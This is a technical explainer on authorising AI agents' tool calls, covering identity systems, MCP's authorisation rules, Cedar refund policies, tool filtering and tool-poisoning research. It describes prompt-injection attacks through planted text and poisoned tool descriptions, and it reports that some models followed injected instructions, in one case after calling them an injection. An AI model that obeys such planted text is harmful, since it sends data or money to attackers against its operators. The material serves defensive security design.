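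Microsoft has made Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, generally available. Each agent identity comes from a "blueprint" for a class of agents, so an administrator can cut off every agent of one kind at once. An identity can have a human sponsor, and a workflow can transfer the sponsorship when that person leaves. Microsoft supplies separate policy templates for agents that act alone and agents that act for users. It also provides a guide to using the system with agents on Amazon Bedrock.

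Foundry creates these identities automatically, but as of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that all unpublished agents in a project share one. If a developer gives that identity access to payment records for one prototype, every other prototype in the project gains the same access, including one that reads manuals from outside suppliers. An attacker who injects instructions into the least secure prototype can therefore use permissions granted for another, and a log that records only the identity can't show which prototype made the call.

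Microsoft warns that the shared identity has a broader blast radius and advises publishing any agent that needs tighter control. Publishing gives the agent a distinct identity, but the old permissions don't carry over, so administrators have to assign them again. This is a good time to leave some out, but the agent also stops working at this point, and someone in a hurry may grant too many.

Google Cloud protects each agent's ID with two cryptographic checks. mTLS makes both ends of a connection prove who they are with certificates. DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token can't be used without the key. When an agent calls a tool, Google's gateway checks whether the agent's identity may reach that destination, and refuses by default. An administrator can also limit what an agent can access, regardless of its other permissions. These checks concern the agent and the destination,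 so a rule that depends on the customer needs another mechanism, such as a custom authorisation service attached to the gateway.

The gateway in AWS's AgentCore can apply rules based on claims about the user, which are statements in a signed token, such as the customer's tier in AWS's retail example. If the gateway then presents its own service role to the order system behind the tool, the order system can't identify the customer, so it can't catch a mistake in the gateway's rules.

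### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

MCP launched in November 2024 without an authorisation framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separated the tool server from the service that issues tokens. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) classifies MCP servers as "resource servers", which accept tokens, and requires clients to name the intended server in each token request. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the login company Okta, explained that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins. A company could therefore use its existing login system for both.

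The November 2025 revision made smaller changes, listed in *Key Changes* (2025) from Model Context Protocol. It added another way for clients to find the right authorisation server and let them request further scopes when needed. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, through a document at a web address they control. The July 2026 revision deprecates the older method, in which a client registers itself with each authorisation server.

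A rule on validating the issuer, the authorisation server that sent a response, also dates from July 2026. An agent may deal with several authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the agent's client into sending them a login code issued by an honest one. Lauber (2026) proposed the rule to stop these "mix-up" attacks.

The issuer-identification rule is mandatory for clients but only recommended for authorisation servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), authorisation servers "should" include their identifier in the `iss` field of a response. If the field is present, the client must compare it with the issuer it recorded earlier before redeeming the code. If the field is missing, the client must reject the response if the server has advertised that it sends one; otherwise, the client may proceed. An exchange with no issuer check can therefore comply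 with the July 2026 rules. According to Model Context Protocol, a later revision is expected to make the field compulsory.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP, so a server that asks for no credential can still comply with the specification. Tigera, a security vendor, approves of the July changes in its review *MCP's Auth Hardening*, but notes that they strengthen how a client authenticates to a server. Agent identity, delegation, audit and decisions about each request remain the enterprise's job.

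The protocol lets a server refuse a single call by replying that the token's scope is too narrow and naming the scope required. The server may take the call's arguments into account when it does this. The client should then request the new scope together with all the earlier ones. This spares the user repeated prompts, but the token tends to gain permissions as the session goes on. An instruction injected late in a long session may therefore run with more permissions than one injected at the start.

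### Enterprise-managed authorisation

Under the standard rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each employee approves each server individually. A company with 2,000 employees and 15 servers could need 30,000 separate approvals, with no central record of who connected what. In June 2026, the MCP project announced that enterprise-managed authorisation, an extension meant to fix this, was stable. Parecki had proposed it a year earlier in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (2025).

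The extension leaves the access decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. Suppose the retailer gives its support staff an assistant that can use the order server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an employee logs in once and the assistant receives proof of her identity. The assistant sends this proof to the identity provider and requests access to the order server. The identity provider checks her groups and role, and issues a grant if company policy allows it. The assistant exchanges the grant for an access token at the order server's own authorisation server, then reuses that token across calls.

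Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code, and the first servers to support it came from companies such as Asana, Atlassian and Figma. The extension is off by default, and it suits employees better than the retailer's customers because customers don't appear in the staff directory.

The identity provider applies its policy before the client receives the access token and plays no part in the calls that follow. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, describes the grant as a way to ask the company whether the client may access a particular remote server. Approval covers both the £30 refund and the £3,000 one unless the order server or a gateway makes further checks. InfoQ (2026) also reported that the design separates identity policy from the tool call.

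Central control lets an administrator withdraw a departing employee's access in one place. Model Context Protocol's documentation states that this takes effect immediately. However, the published flow has no step in which a tool server checks with the identity provider again, so a token the assistant already holds would presumably work until it expires, unless the server has another way to cancel it.

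### What credentials servers actually use

Many MCP servers use neither delegation nor short-lived tokens. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), the best-known survey, from the security company Astrix, examined 5,205 code repositories. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static credentials, which are long-lived keys or tokens that people rarely change, while 8.5% used OAuth. The credential type was unclear for another 26.4%.

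These figures are rougher than they look. Astrix had a language model read each project's developer-written README, but did not examine the code or any running server. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the true number of servers is probably nearer 3,700 than the headline 5,200. The search also favoured popular projects. Astrix sells credential management, so it has an interest in the results, although the large "unclear" group suggests that it didn't force them.

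Two later studies tested servers on the internet instead. In May 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 servers exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported a worse result in August, with 380 of the 414 live servers it audited (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Some static tokens were predictable or empty. Across a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands for anyone who connected.

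The 8.5% figure describes published code, the 30% and 8% figures describe different sets of live servers, and researchers can more easily audit a server that lets them in, so the three figures don't establish a rise and fall in the use of OAuth. None of the surveys covers servers inside company networks, where most of the retailer's tools would run. The surveys all show that a company can't assume that a server it finds online checks who is calling.

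Static keys also leak. GitGuardian, which scans code for exposed credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked. It partly blames set-up guides that tell developers to paste a key straight into the file.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) pointed out that many of the business systems behind the tools don't support OAuth, so carelessness isn't the only reason for static keys. A free tool from Astrix fetches such a key from a vault when the server starts, but Skverer concedes that this doesn't limit what the key can access or how long it lasts. The system behind the tool still receives the same account name for every user, so any check on the customer has to happen before the call reaches that system.

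## Deciding each tool call outside the model

Neither a credential nor a token's scope limits the size of a refund. To enforce a limit, software outside the model has to check each call, including its arguments, and allow or refuse it. The model can't make this decision itself, because a sentence planted in its input can change both the call and the model's output about whether the call is allowed.

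### The inputs to a decision

The decision on a tool call depends on five inputs:

decision(principal, tool, arguments, resource, context) = allow or refuse

In the kettle example, the principal is customer 4417, and the support agent acts for her. The tool is `process_refund`, and its arguments are the order number, the amount and the reason. The resource is the order. The context is anything else the software can establish, such as the time or whether the conversation already includes a supplier's text.

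An authorisation check that leaves out an input fails in a predictable way. If it ignores the principal, one customer can get a refund on another's order, and if it ignores the arguments, it treats refunds of every size the same. A gateway that checks only whether an agent may use a tool has both weaknesses.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same list in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* for a checkpoint they built at the data company Redpanda, but they replace the formula's "context" with "trusted external state". The word "trusted" matters because an attacker who controls the model's output can fake some inputs but not others.

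### Permit and forbid rules in AgentCore

Policy in AgentCore, AWS's version of this check, became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation.

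Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource, and it may add conditions about the user's token or the call's arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how Cedar combines the rules.

1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the gateway refuses it.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the gateway allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses it.

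An empty set of rules blocks every tool call, and a new tool stays unusable until somebody writes a permit rule for it. A forbid rule overrides all permit rules that match the same call. The order of the rules does not matter, so the fraud team can add a forbid rule without reading the support team's rules.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so evaluation is fast and identical requests always get the same decision. A language model can't guarantee that, even with the same rules in its prompt.

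### A refund policy for the retailer

The retailer wants its agent to refund up to £100 to the customer in the conversation, unless the fraud team is reviewing her account. The policy could look like this, with the gateway name shortened and amounts in pence so that the rule compares whole numbers.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___process_refund",
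  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_number") &&
  context.input.customer_number ==
    principal.getTag("customer_number") &&
  context.input.amount_pence <= 10000
};

forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account_status") &&
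  principal.getTag("account_status") == "under_review"
};
```

`principal.getTag` reads a claim from the customer's signed token, while `context.input` reads an argument the model wrote. The retailer has added a customer number to the tool's arguments so that the rule can compare it with the claim. Three calls then have the following results.

| Call | Signed claims | Model's arguments | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
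|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for the cracked kettle | Customer 4417, account normal | Customer 4417, 3,499 pence | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| Refund inflated by planted text | Customer 4417, account normal | Customer 4417, 300,000 pence | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refuse, because no rule matches |
| Refund on an account under review | Customer 5120, account under review | Customer 5120, 3,499 pence | Matches | Matches | Refuse, because forbid wins |

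The policy still allows a £95 refund for the £34.99 kettle if planted text makes the model request it. Capping refunds at the item's price would stop this, but the price is in the order record, which the gateway doesn't have. In AgentCore the Cedar "resource" is the gateway, and the order appears only as a number in the model's arguments. AWS says standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request. For the same reason, the gateway can confirm that the call names customer 4417 but not that the order is hers, which only the order system can check.

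### When the model supplies the evidence

A tool call's arguments can be false from the start. The model can't alter a signed claim, but the claim can go out of date. If the fraud team opens a review just after the customer logs in, her token may still describe the account as normal until it expires.

One of AWS's examples shows how easy this is to overlook. To demonstrate that rule order doesn't matter, AWS pairs a rule permitting refunds under $500 with a rule forbidding refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The forbid rule reads the order date from the tool's input, which the model writes. If text in a manual leads the model to enter last Tuesday's date for a two-year-old order, the forbid rule doesn't match and a refund under $500 goes through. The same post explains that tool inputs come from the model, but it still presents the rule as blocking every late refund.

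The simplest fix is to remove the date from the tool's arguments. The refund service takes the order number, reads the date and price from its own record, and applies the 90-day limit itself. The model can still supply the wrong order number, but the service will check that order's true date and owner.

Dogwood, a policy language from AWS, offers another fix. It extends Cedar with rules about earlier events in a session. In an AWS example, a policy permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The retailer could likewise permit a refund only if `get_order` had recently returned the same order number and date. The returned date comes from the order system, so a date the model made up wouldn't match it.

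The transfer example is weaker than the refund version would be. An attacker who controls the model's output could have the agent look up the attacker's own account and then send money to it, unless another rule limits the look-ups. The history records only that a look-up took place. It is more helpful when the look-up returns a fact the attacker can't choose, such as the date of an old order.

InfoQ (2026) also describes drawbacks to Dogwood. The gateway has to store a record of events, and evaluation can take longer as the record grows. Agents often make several calls at once, and a rule that works when calls arrive in turn can fail when they overlap. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar don't work on the new conditions. If a rule needs only an order date, it is easier to get it from the refund service's record.

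### Finding mistakes in the rules

Those analysis tools are a large part of AWS's case for Cedar. When an administrator writes a rule, AgentCore generates a formal schema from the tool definitions and checks the rule against it. If the retailer's rule misspells `amount_pence`, the check fails before anyone deploys the rule. The check tests whether the rule refers to real tools and arguments, but not whether the value in a later call is true.

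AWS then converts the rules into mathematical formulas and checks them for logical errors. In one AWS example, a rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, which no customer can satisfy. In another, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis also compares rules with each other, and would find, for instance, that a rule forbidding gold customers' refunds under $500 cancels one permitting their refunds under $100.

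The analysis is most useful when somebody edits an existing rule. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator changes the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200 items. The new version permits more than the old one, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. A person could easily miss this because the extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the analysis shows that the new rules are more permissive.

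Analysing a policy can't establish whether it matches what the company meant. In April 2026, AWS's page on Cedar policies stated a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", followed by a rule that permits amounts under 500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement, but the gateway refuses it. AWS's page about writing policies in plain language, which warns that policies must be unambiguous, words the same refund rule as "less than $500". Both versions are valid Cedar, so a proof can't show which one is intended. The mistake is harmless here, but people and models both make it when they turn a sentence into code. A company can catch it by testing each rule with calls just below, at and just above the limit.

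Greenlight, the preview from AWS's re:Invent conference, automates more of this work. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicts between rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, then enforces the approved rules.

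The model's role ends before enforcement, so a sentence planted in a live conversation can't override the rule. Planted text could still influence a draft if the company gives the model documents that outsiders or careless insiders can edit. Logs have a similar problem, because an agent that has always had too much access will have a history of using it. The people who approve the drafts need to look for both planted text and excessive access.

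In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice of AWS argues for fixed rules by calculating that an agent handling 100,000 airline booking changes a day with a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. He also concedes that Greenlight's proofs apply only to the policies and system that a customer has specified and modelled. If the model of the system treated the false date as true, a correct proof about the 90-day rule would not detect it.

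### Hiding tools from the model

A gateway can also filter tools before the model chooses one. When an agent requests the list of tools, AgentCore leaves out any that the current rules would always refuse. If the retailer's order server offers a `delete_customer` tool and no rule permits it, the model never receives its definition.

The filter hides only tools that the gateway would refuse whatever the arguments. `process_refund` stays on the list because the gateway would allow a £34.99 refund, and the amount isn't known when the list is filtered. Most of the tools that an agent needs for its job are likewise allowed with some arguments and refused with others, so the gateway must still check each call to catch misuse.

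That check has to cover hidden tools too because, as Millstone and colleagues point out, hiding a tool is insufficient while it remains callable. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists, but a planted passage could contain the tool's name. In AgentCore, a call to `delete_customer` would still fail, because no permit rule matches it.

### Uppala's test of prompts against filtering

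Many developers would find it easier to list the permitted tools in the prompt and instruct the model to use no others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measures how well this works, using 507 tool definitions based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool is labelled with a domain, such as payments or analytics, and 200 tasks are designed to get an agent from one domain to use a tool from another.

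The tasks came in four groups of 50. In one group, the requester asked for the forbidden operation outright, and in another only implied it. In the third, the requester claimed authority, for example by claiming to be the chief financial officer and asking for an urgent refund. Tasks in the fourth began with a harmless request and led up to a forbidden one. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, depending on the domains.

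Each model did the tasks with the full tool list and no guidance, then with the full list and a prompt that named the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the last condition, a proxy filtered the list by the agent's role, so the model received only permitted tools. The table also includes a separate test on 140 ordinary requests that the agents were allowed to carry out.

| | Full list | Full list with prompted allowlist | Filtered list |
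|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose a forbidden tool (200 adversarial tasks)** | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| **Completed an ordinary request (140 requests)** | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. With 200 tasks per model, the gap between Llama's 4% and Qwen's 37% is too large to be due to chance. Claims of authority were the most effective attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist.

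The zeros follow from the design. A model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't contain it, so any model would score zero as long as the proxy applied the right labels. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model produces the name of a hidden tool. Uppala himself presents the result this way, and the experiment's main finding is how unreliable the prompted allowlist was.

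Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every adversarial task, which probably raised the failure rates because they couldn't refuse or ask a question. In a further test, he gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy and left them free not to call a tool. With the allowlist, Haiku called no tool 99% of the time, Qwen 35% and Llama 13%. With filtering, the figures were 99%, 86% and 29%. These figures don't show how many of the remaining calls were forbidden, so they can't be used to correct the main result, but they suggest that Haiku would do much better in normal use than 11.5% implies.

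Two of the models are small and date from 2024, and Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025. Uppala didn't test newer models, which may follow an allowlist more closely. A company would still have to measure that for each new model and kind of attack, whereas the filter works the same way for all of them.

Filtering added little delay. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a list of tools, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Uppala compares this with the half-second to 30 seconds a model typically needs. He ran everything on one machine, so a company with a remote policy service and heavy traffic should expect longer delays.

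With the filtered list, Llama completed more ordinary requests and Qwen completed fewer. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so Qwen's decline came from how the model behaved with a different set of tools. Haiku's scores were low in every condition, so they are a poor guide to how much filtering reduces task completion.

Uppala's rules also restrict tools only by domain. They keep an analytics agent from using `process_refund`, but the retailer's support agent needs that tool, and nothing in the experiment would limit its refunds to £100.

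### Narrowing a call or holding it

The checkpoint that Millstone and colleagues describe can allow or refuse a call, but it can also change the call before it reaches the business system, remove parts of the response, or hold the call until a person decides.

Removing fields the task doesn't need from a tool's response helps protect against planted text. A refund decision needs the items, price and date that `get_order` returns, but not the delivery instructions. If the checkpoint drops the delivery instructions, text planted there never reaches the model. The agent still has to read the customer's complaint, so text planted in the complaint can reach the model.

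Holding a call for human approval would suit refunds between £100 and £500. In the Redpanda design, the request waits on a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and it is refused if nobody answers in time. An approval must cover only the exact request that the checkpoint held, so the model can't change the amount afterwards. The retailer should keep these holds rare, because AWS warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

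The design also separates the rules set by the team that owns the data from those set by each agent's developers. The data team sets an upper limit, which the developers can lower but not raise. At the retailer, the payments team might cap refunds at £500 for every agent, and the support agent's developers could reduce that to £100 for their own agent without approval.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with four models and simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% for baseline agents, which had instructions in their prompts but no checkpoint, to 0.2% for agents with the checkpoint.

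The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although some of the lost work had depended on data they shouldn't have had. The rate of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. Redpanda uses a fuller version of the system in production and has an interest in the result, but the paper also reports failures. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the model had never received but had inferred from other information. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed information.

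A refusal can leak information too. If the gateway replies that refunds above £100 need approval, the limit enters the model's input, and the next call may be for £99. The Redpanda checkpoint returns a failure without naming the rule. This makes it harder for the agent to correct mistakes, and an attacker can still find the limit by trial and error.

### The checks on Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google's Agent Gateway checks an agent's outgoing call in a fixed order. The first check is IAM, Google Cloud's system of access permissions, which refuses the call unless a policy gives the agent's identity access to the destination. The gateway then looks for the destination in Agent Registry. An unregistered destination needs an explicit policy for its web address. If the call passes, the gateway can apply Model Armor, semantic governance policies (rules written in plain language) and any authorisation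 service the company has attached.

The gateway can read the details of MCP requests and restrict particular tools. It doesn't do this for other protocols, so when the agent calls a tool through an ordinary web interface, the gateway checks the destination but not the details of the request. The retailer could enforce its £100 limit in an attached authorisation service, using logic similar to Cedar's.

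Semantic policies let an administrator write rules in English that are awkward to write as code, such as "the agent must not email anyone outside the company after reading customer records." Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends semantic policies for preventing unsafe combinations of tools. Google's overview doesn't name the mechanism, but applying an English sentence to a new call almost certainly takes a language model. Such a check can catch misuse that nobody wrote a precise rule for, but it can also be wrong or be misled by the text it examines, so it should supplement the IAM check rather than replace it.

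Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to include Bedrock Guardrails, which screen the inputs and outputs of calls for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A single policy can therefore combine an exact limit on a refund with an estimate of whether text is malicious. Administrators need to distinguish the two, because an attacker's wording can affect the estimate but not how the limit is enforced.

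Microsoft's recent announcements focus on supervising agents across a company. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) described Agent 365 as an "observability platform for AI" and reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since May. Clubic's *Microsoft prépare un vrai service de sécurité pour superviser les agents IA* describes how Agent 365 extends Microsoft's identity, threat-detection and data-protection products to agents, including those built with other companies' tools.

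Monitoring can help a company find agents with too much access, but it doesn't block a refund. Of Microsoft's announcements, the Agent Control Specification, an open-source project from its Build conference earlier in 2026, comes closest to doing that. Clubic reports that it defines where developers should place checks so that they run before an agent takes a sensitive action. Someone still has to write those checks. An Entra permission controls only who may reach the payment system, so a company using Foundry should determine which component will read the amount in a refund call and refuse the call when necessary.

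| Platform and check | What it examines | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: Cedar rules | User claims, tool, arguments | Fixed logic |
| AWS: Dogwood rules | The same, plus earlier events in the session | Fixed logic and a stored history |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Text going into and out of calls | Largely detection by models |
| Google: IAM and registry | Agent identity and destination, plus the tool for MCP traffic | Fixed logic |
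| Google: Model Armor | Prompts, tool payloads and responses | Largely detection by models |
| Google: semantic policies | Calls, against plain-language rules | Almost certainly a language model |
| Microsoft: Entra permissions | Identity of the agent and any user | Fixed logic |
| Microsoft: Agent Control Specification | Steps before sensitive actions | Depends on the check that developers attach |

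### One gateway or a check in every service

AWS argues for making these decisions in one place, outside both the agent and the tools, mainly because this is easier to maintain. Checks inside each tool's code can be sound, but a company with hundreds of tools ends up with hundreds of separate checks, and auditors can't easily establish what an agent may do. With a central gateway, auditors can read one set of rules, which the model cannot alter.

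Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the access-management company Gluu, argues that a company that enforces its rules only at the gateway recreates the old trusted network, because it treats all traffic beyond the gateway as trusted. Zero-trust designs are supposed to avoid this. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports his talk at the 2026 MCP Dev Summit in New York. He would put a policy engine in every service, so that an intruder who reached the retailer's refund service by another route would still face a check.

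Schwartz accepts that this produces many more decision logs and that people will need better tools to act on them. Like AWS, he recommends writing the rules in Cedar, but he disagrees with AWS about where to run them. Schwartz and AWS both have products that fit their advice.

The false order date suggests dividing the checks between the gateway and the refund service. The gateway has the customer's claims and receives calls to every tool, so it suits rules about which tools an agent may use and how large a refund may be. The refund service has the order record, so it can check, without relying on facts from the model, that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount doesn't exceed the price, that 90 days haven't passed and that nobody has already refunded the item.

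With both checks in place, a mistake in one does less harm. If the refund service has a bug in its ownership check, the gateway still limits each payment to £100. If somebody accidentally raises the gateway's limit, the service still won't refund more than the price of the kettle. However, the ownership check depends on the gateway passing on the customer's identity in an exchanged token.

Some of the retailer's older systems can't accept such a token or run a policy engine. For those, the retailer may have to check calls at the gateway, or it can put a small service in front of the old system, as it did with the order database. The retailer should then block every other network route to that system, or Schwartz's intruder can bypass the check.

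The agent can also bypass the gateway. AWS's guarantee covers only tool traffic that passes through the gateway, and Millstone and colleagues assume the same of their checkpoint. If a developer connects the support agent directly to a supplier's tool server, no Cedar rule applies to the agent's calls to those tools, and the supplier's tool definitions go straight into the model's input.

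## Controlling which tools an agent can find and load

A supplier's tool definitions matter because the model reads them before it chooses what to do. Suppose the delivery company's parcel-tracking server offers the retailer's support agent one tool, `track_parcel`. The model uses tool descriptions to decide when and how to call all its tools, so a sentence in the `track_parcel` description can change how it calls `send_email`. A tool description can also load in every conversation, while text planted in a manual reaches the model only if a search retrieves it.

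The agent doesn't have to call `track_parcel` for the attack to work. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks in which a legitimate tool does the harm and the hostile tool never runs. In one type, the agent sends the email that the user asked for, but to an address from the hostile tool's description. The gateway receives an ordinary `send_email` call, and the log of calls to the hostile tool stays empty.

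### Poisoned, altered and imitation tools

In tool poisoning, the tool's definition already contains hostile instructions when the company first connects the tool, so a reviewer could catch them by reading the definition.

A tool may be harmless at review but change later, perhaps because its operator has turned hostile or an intruder has taken over the server. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that an MCP client has no built-in way to detect when a server changes a definition the user has already approved. Trusted software has already changed in this way. Help Net Security reports that an attacker hijacked Amazon Q's code editor extension through a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) containing instructions to wipe the user's files and AWS resources.

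An imitation tool attracts calls meant for another tool. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. Giving two tools the same name can make the routing software call the wrong one, a server name that is one letter off can trick a developer into installing the wrong server, and a persuasive description can lead the model to choose the imitation. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites two earlier attacks, ToolHijacker and ToolTweak, as evidence that names and descriptions can bias which tool a model picks.

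Authors use these terms differently. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs used "tool poisoning" for hidden instructions, rug pulls and imitation. The difference between hidden instructions and rug pulls matters because reading a tool's definition once can expose instructions already hidden there, but not changes made later.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

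MCPTox (Wang et al.) tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 cases built around 353 real tools from 45 servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed one argument in a call the user wanted had the highest success rate, 46.7%, probably because the call still matched the request.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They ran each model through 11 frameworks (the code libraries developers use to build agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The table gives some results from both studies.

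| Model | MCPTox, 2025 | Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | Not tested |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Not tested | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not tested | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 0.4% |

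DeepSeek-R1 went from 70.9% to 3.6% under the same model name. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests, so the two columns are not good evidence of a trend.

Comparisons within the July test are safer. Anthropic's three newest models each failed in less than 2% of trials, while its two older ones failed in 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's failure rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The July results suggest that a developer's safety training can outweigh this effect. However, the scenarios used published techniques, which may have been in the newer models' training data, so a new technique could succeed more often.

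An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call aimed at the attacker's server or at planted secret data. The attacker's server received a request in 742 of the 2,113 successful attacks, and received the secret in 255. Many of the other calls went to dummy tools that couldn't send anything, so these figures probably understate what a real attacker would get. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only ten times, but in four of those the model made the call even though its output identified the attack as a prompt injection.

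None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text. Nine of the configurations had rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a name.

A better model may not help against attacks on registration. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that exploited how tools are registered succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on the newer models. The success rate of attacks through tool descriptions varied much more by model, and newer models resisted several of these attacks better.

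The organisations responsible for this software rejected all five of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library is meant to pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. That position is reasonable if somebody has checked the server first, and a company can ensure this with its own registry.

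### Taking one tool through a registry

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, part of its Well-Architected guidance, recommends that agents use only tools that have passed a documented security review. Each entry should have a pinned version, a data classification and a review expiry date. At the retailer, `track_parcel` might go through the following steps.

1. A developer proposes the tool and names an owner, who will answer for it when it changes. If the owner leaves, the retailer appoints another or removes the tool.
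2. A reviewer reads the definition and the code, and lists the permissions the tool needs. The delivery company is unlikely to share its code, so the reviewer concentrates on what the agent will send there and with which credential.
3. The reviewer classifies the data going each way. A parcel number linked to a postcode is customer data, and the reply is text from an outsider, so the orchestrator should label it as external.
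4. The retailer pins the version. For software it installs, it records the exact release and a hash of the package. It doesn't run the delivery company's server, so there it can pin only the web address and the definition.
5. The registry computes a hash of the full definition and signs the record with a key that developers can't use.
6. Somebody other than the developer approves the record.
7. The registry publishes the record to the gateway, and an administrator writes a rule that permits the tool.
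8. Whenever the gateway fetches the server's list of tools, it computes the hash again and compares it with the approved one.
9. After six months the approval expires. If the owner doesn't renew it, the gateway stops loading the tool, and an administrator deletes the rule and revokes the credential.

A server's popularity is a poor substitute for the review. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 public MCP servers and found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of security problems in its code.

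Scanning software can help the reviewer but can't replace her. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because those descriptions told the model to use another tool instead. Some of the attacks it missed were written as company policy or in another language, and others weren't in the description at all.

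False alarms matter less here than when a filter screens every passage the agent reads. If the retailer has 200 tools, a 7.2% false-alarm rate means checking about 14 descriptions by hand, and rechecking them only when they change.

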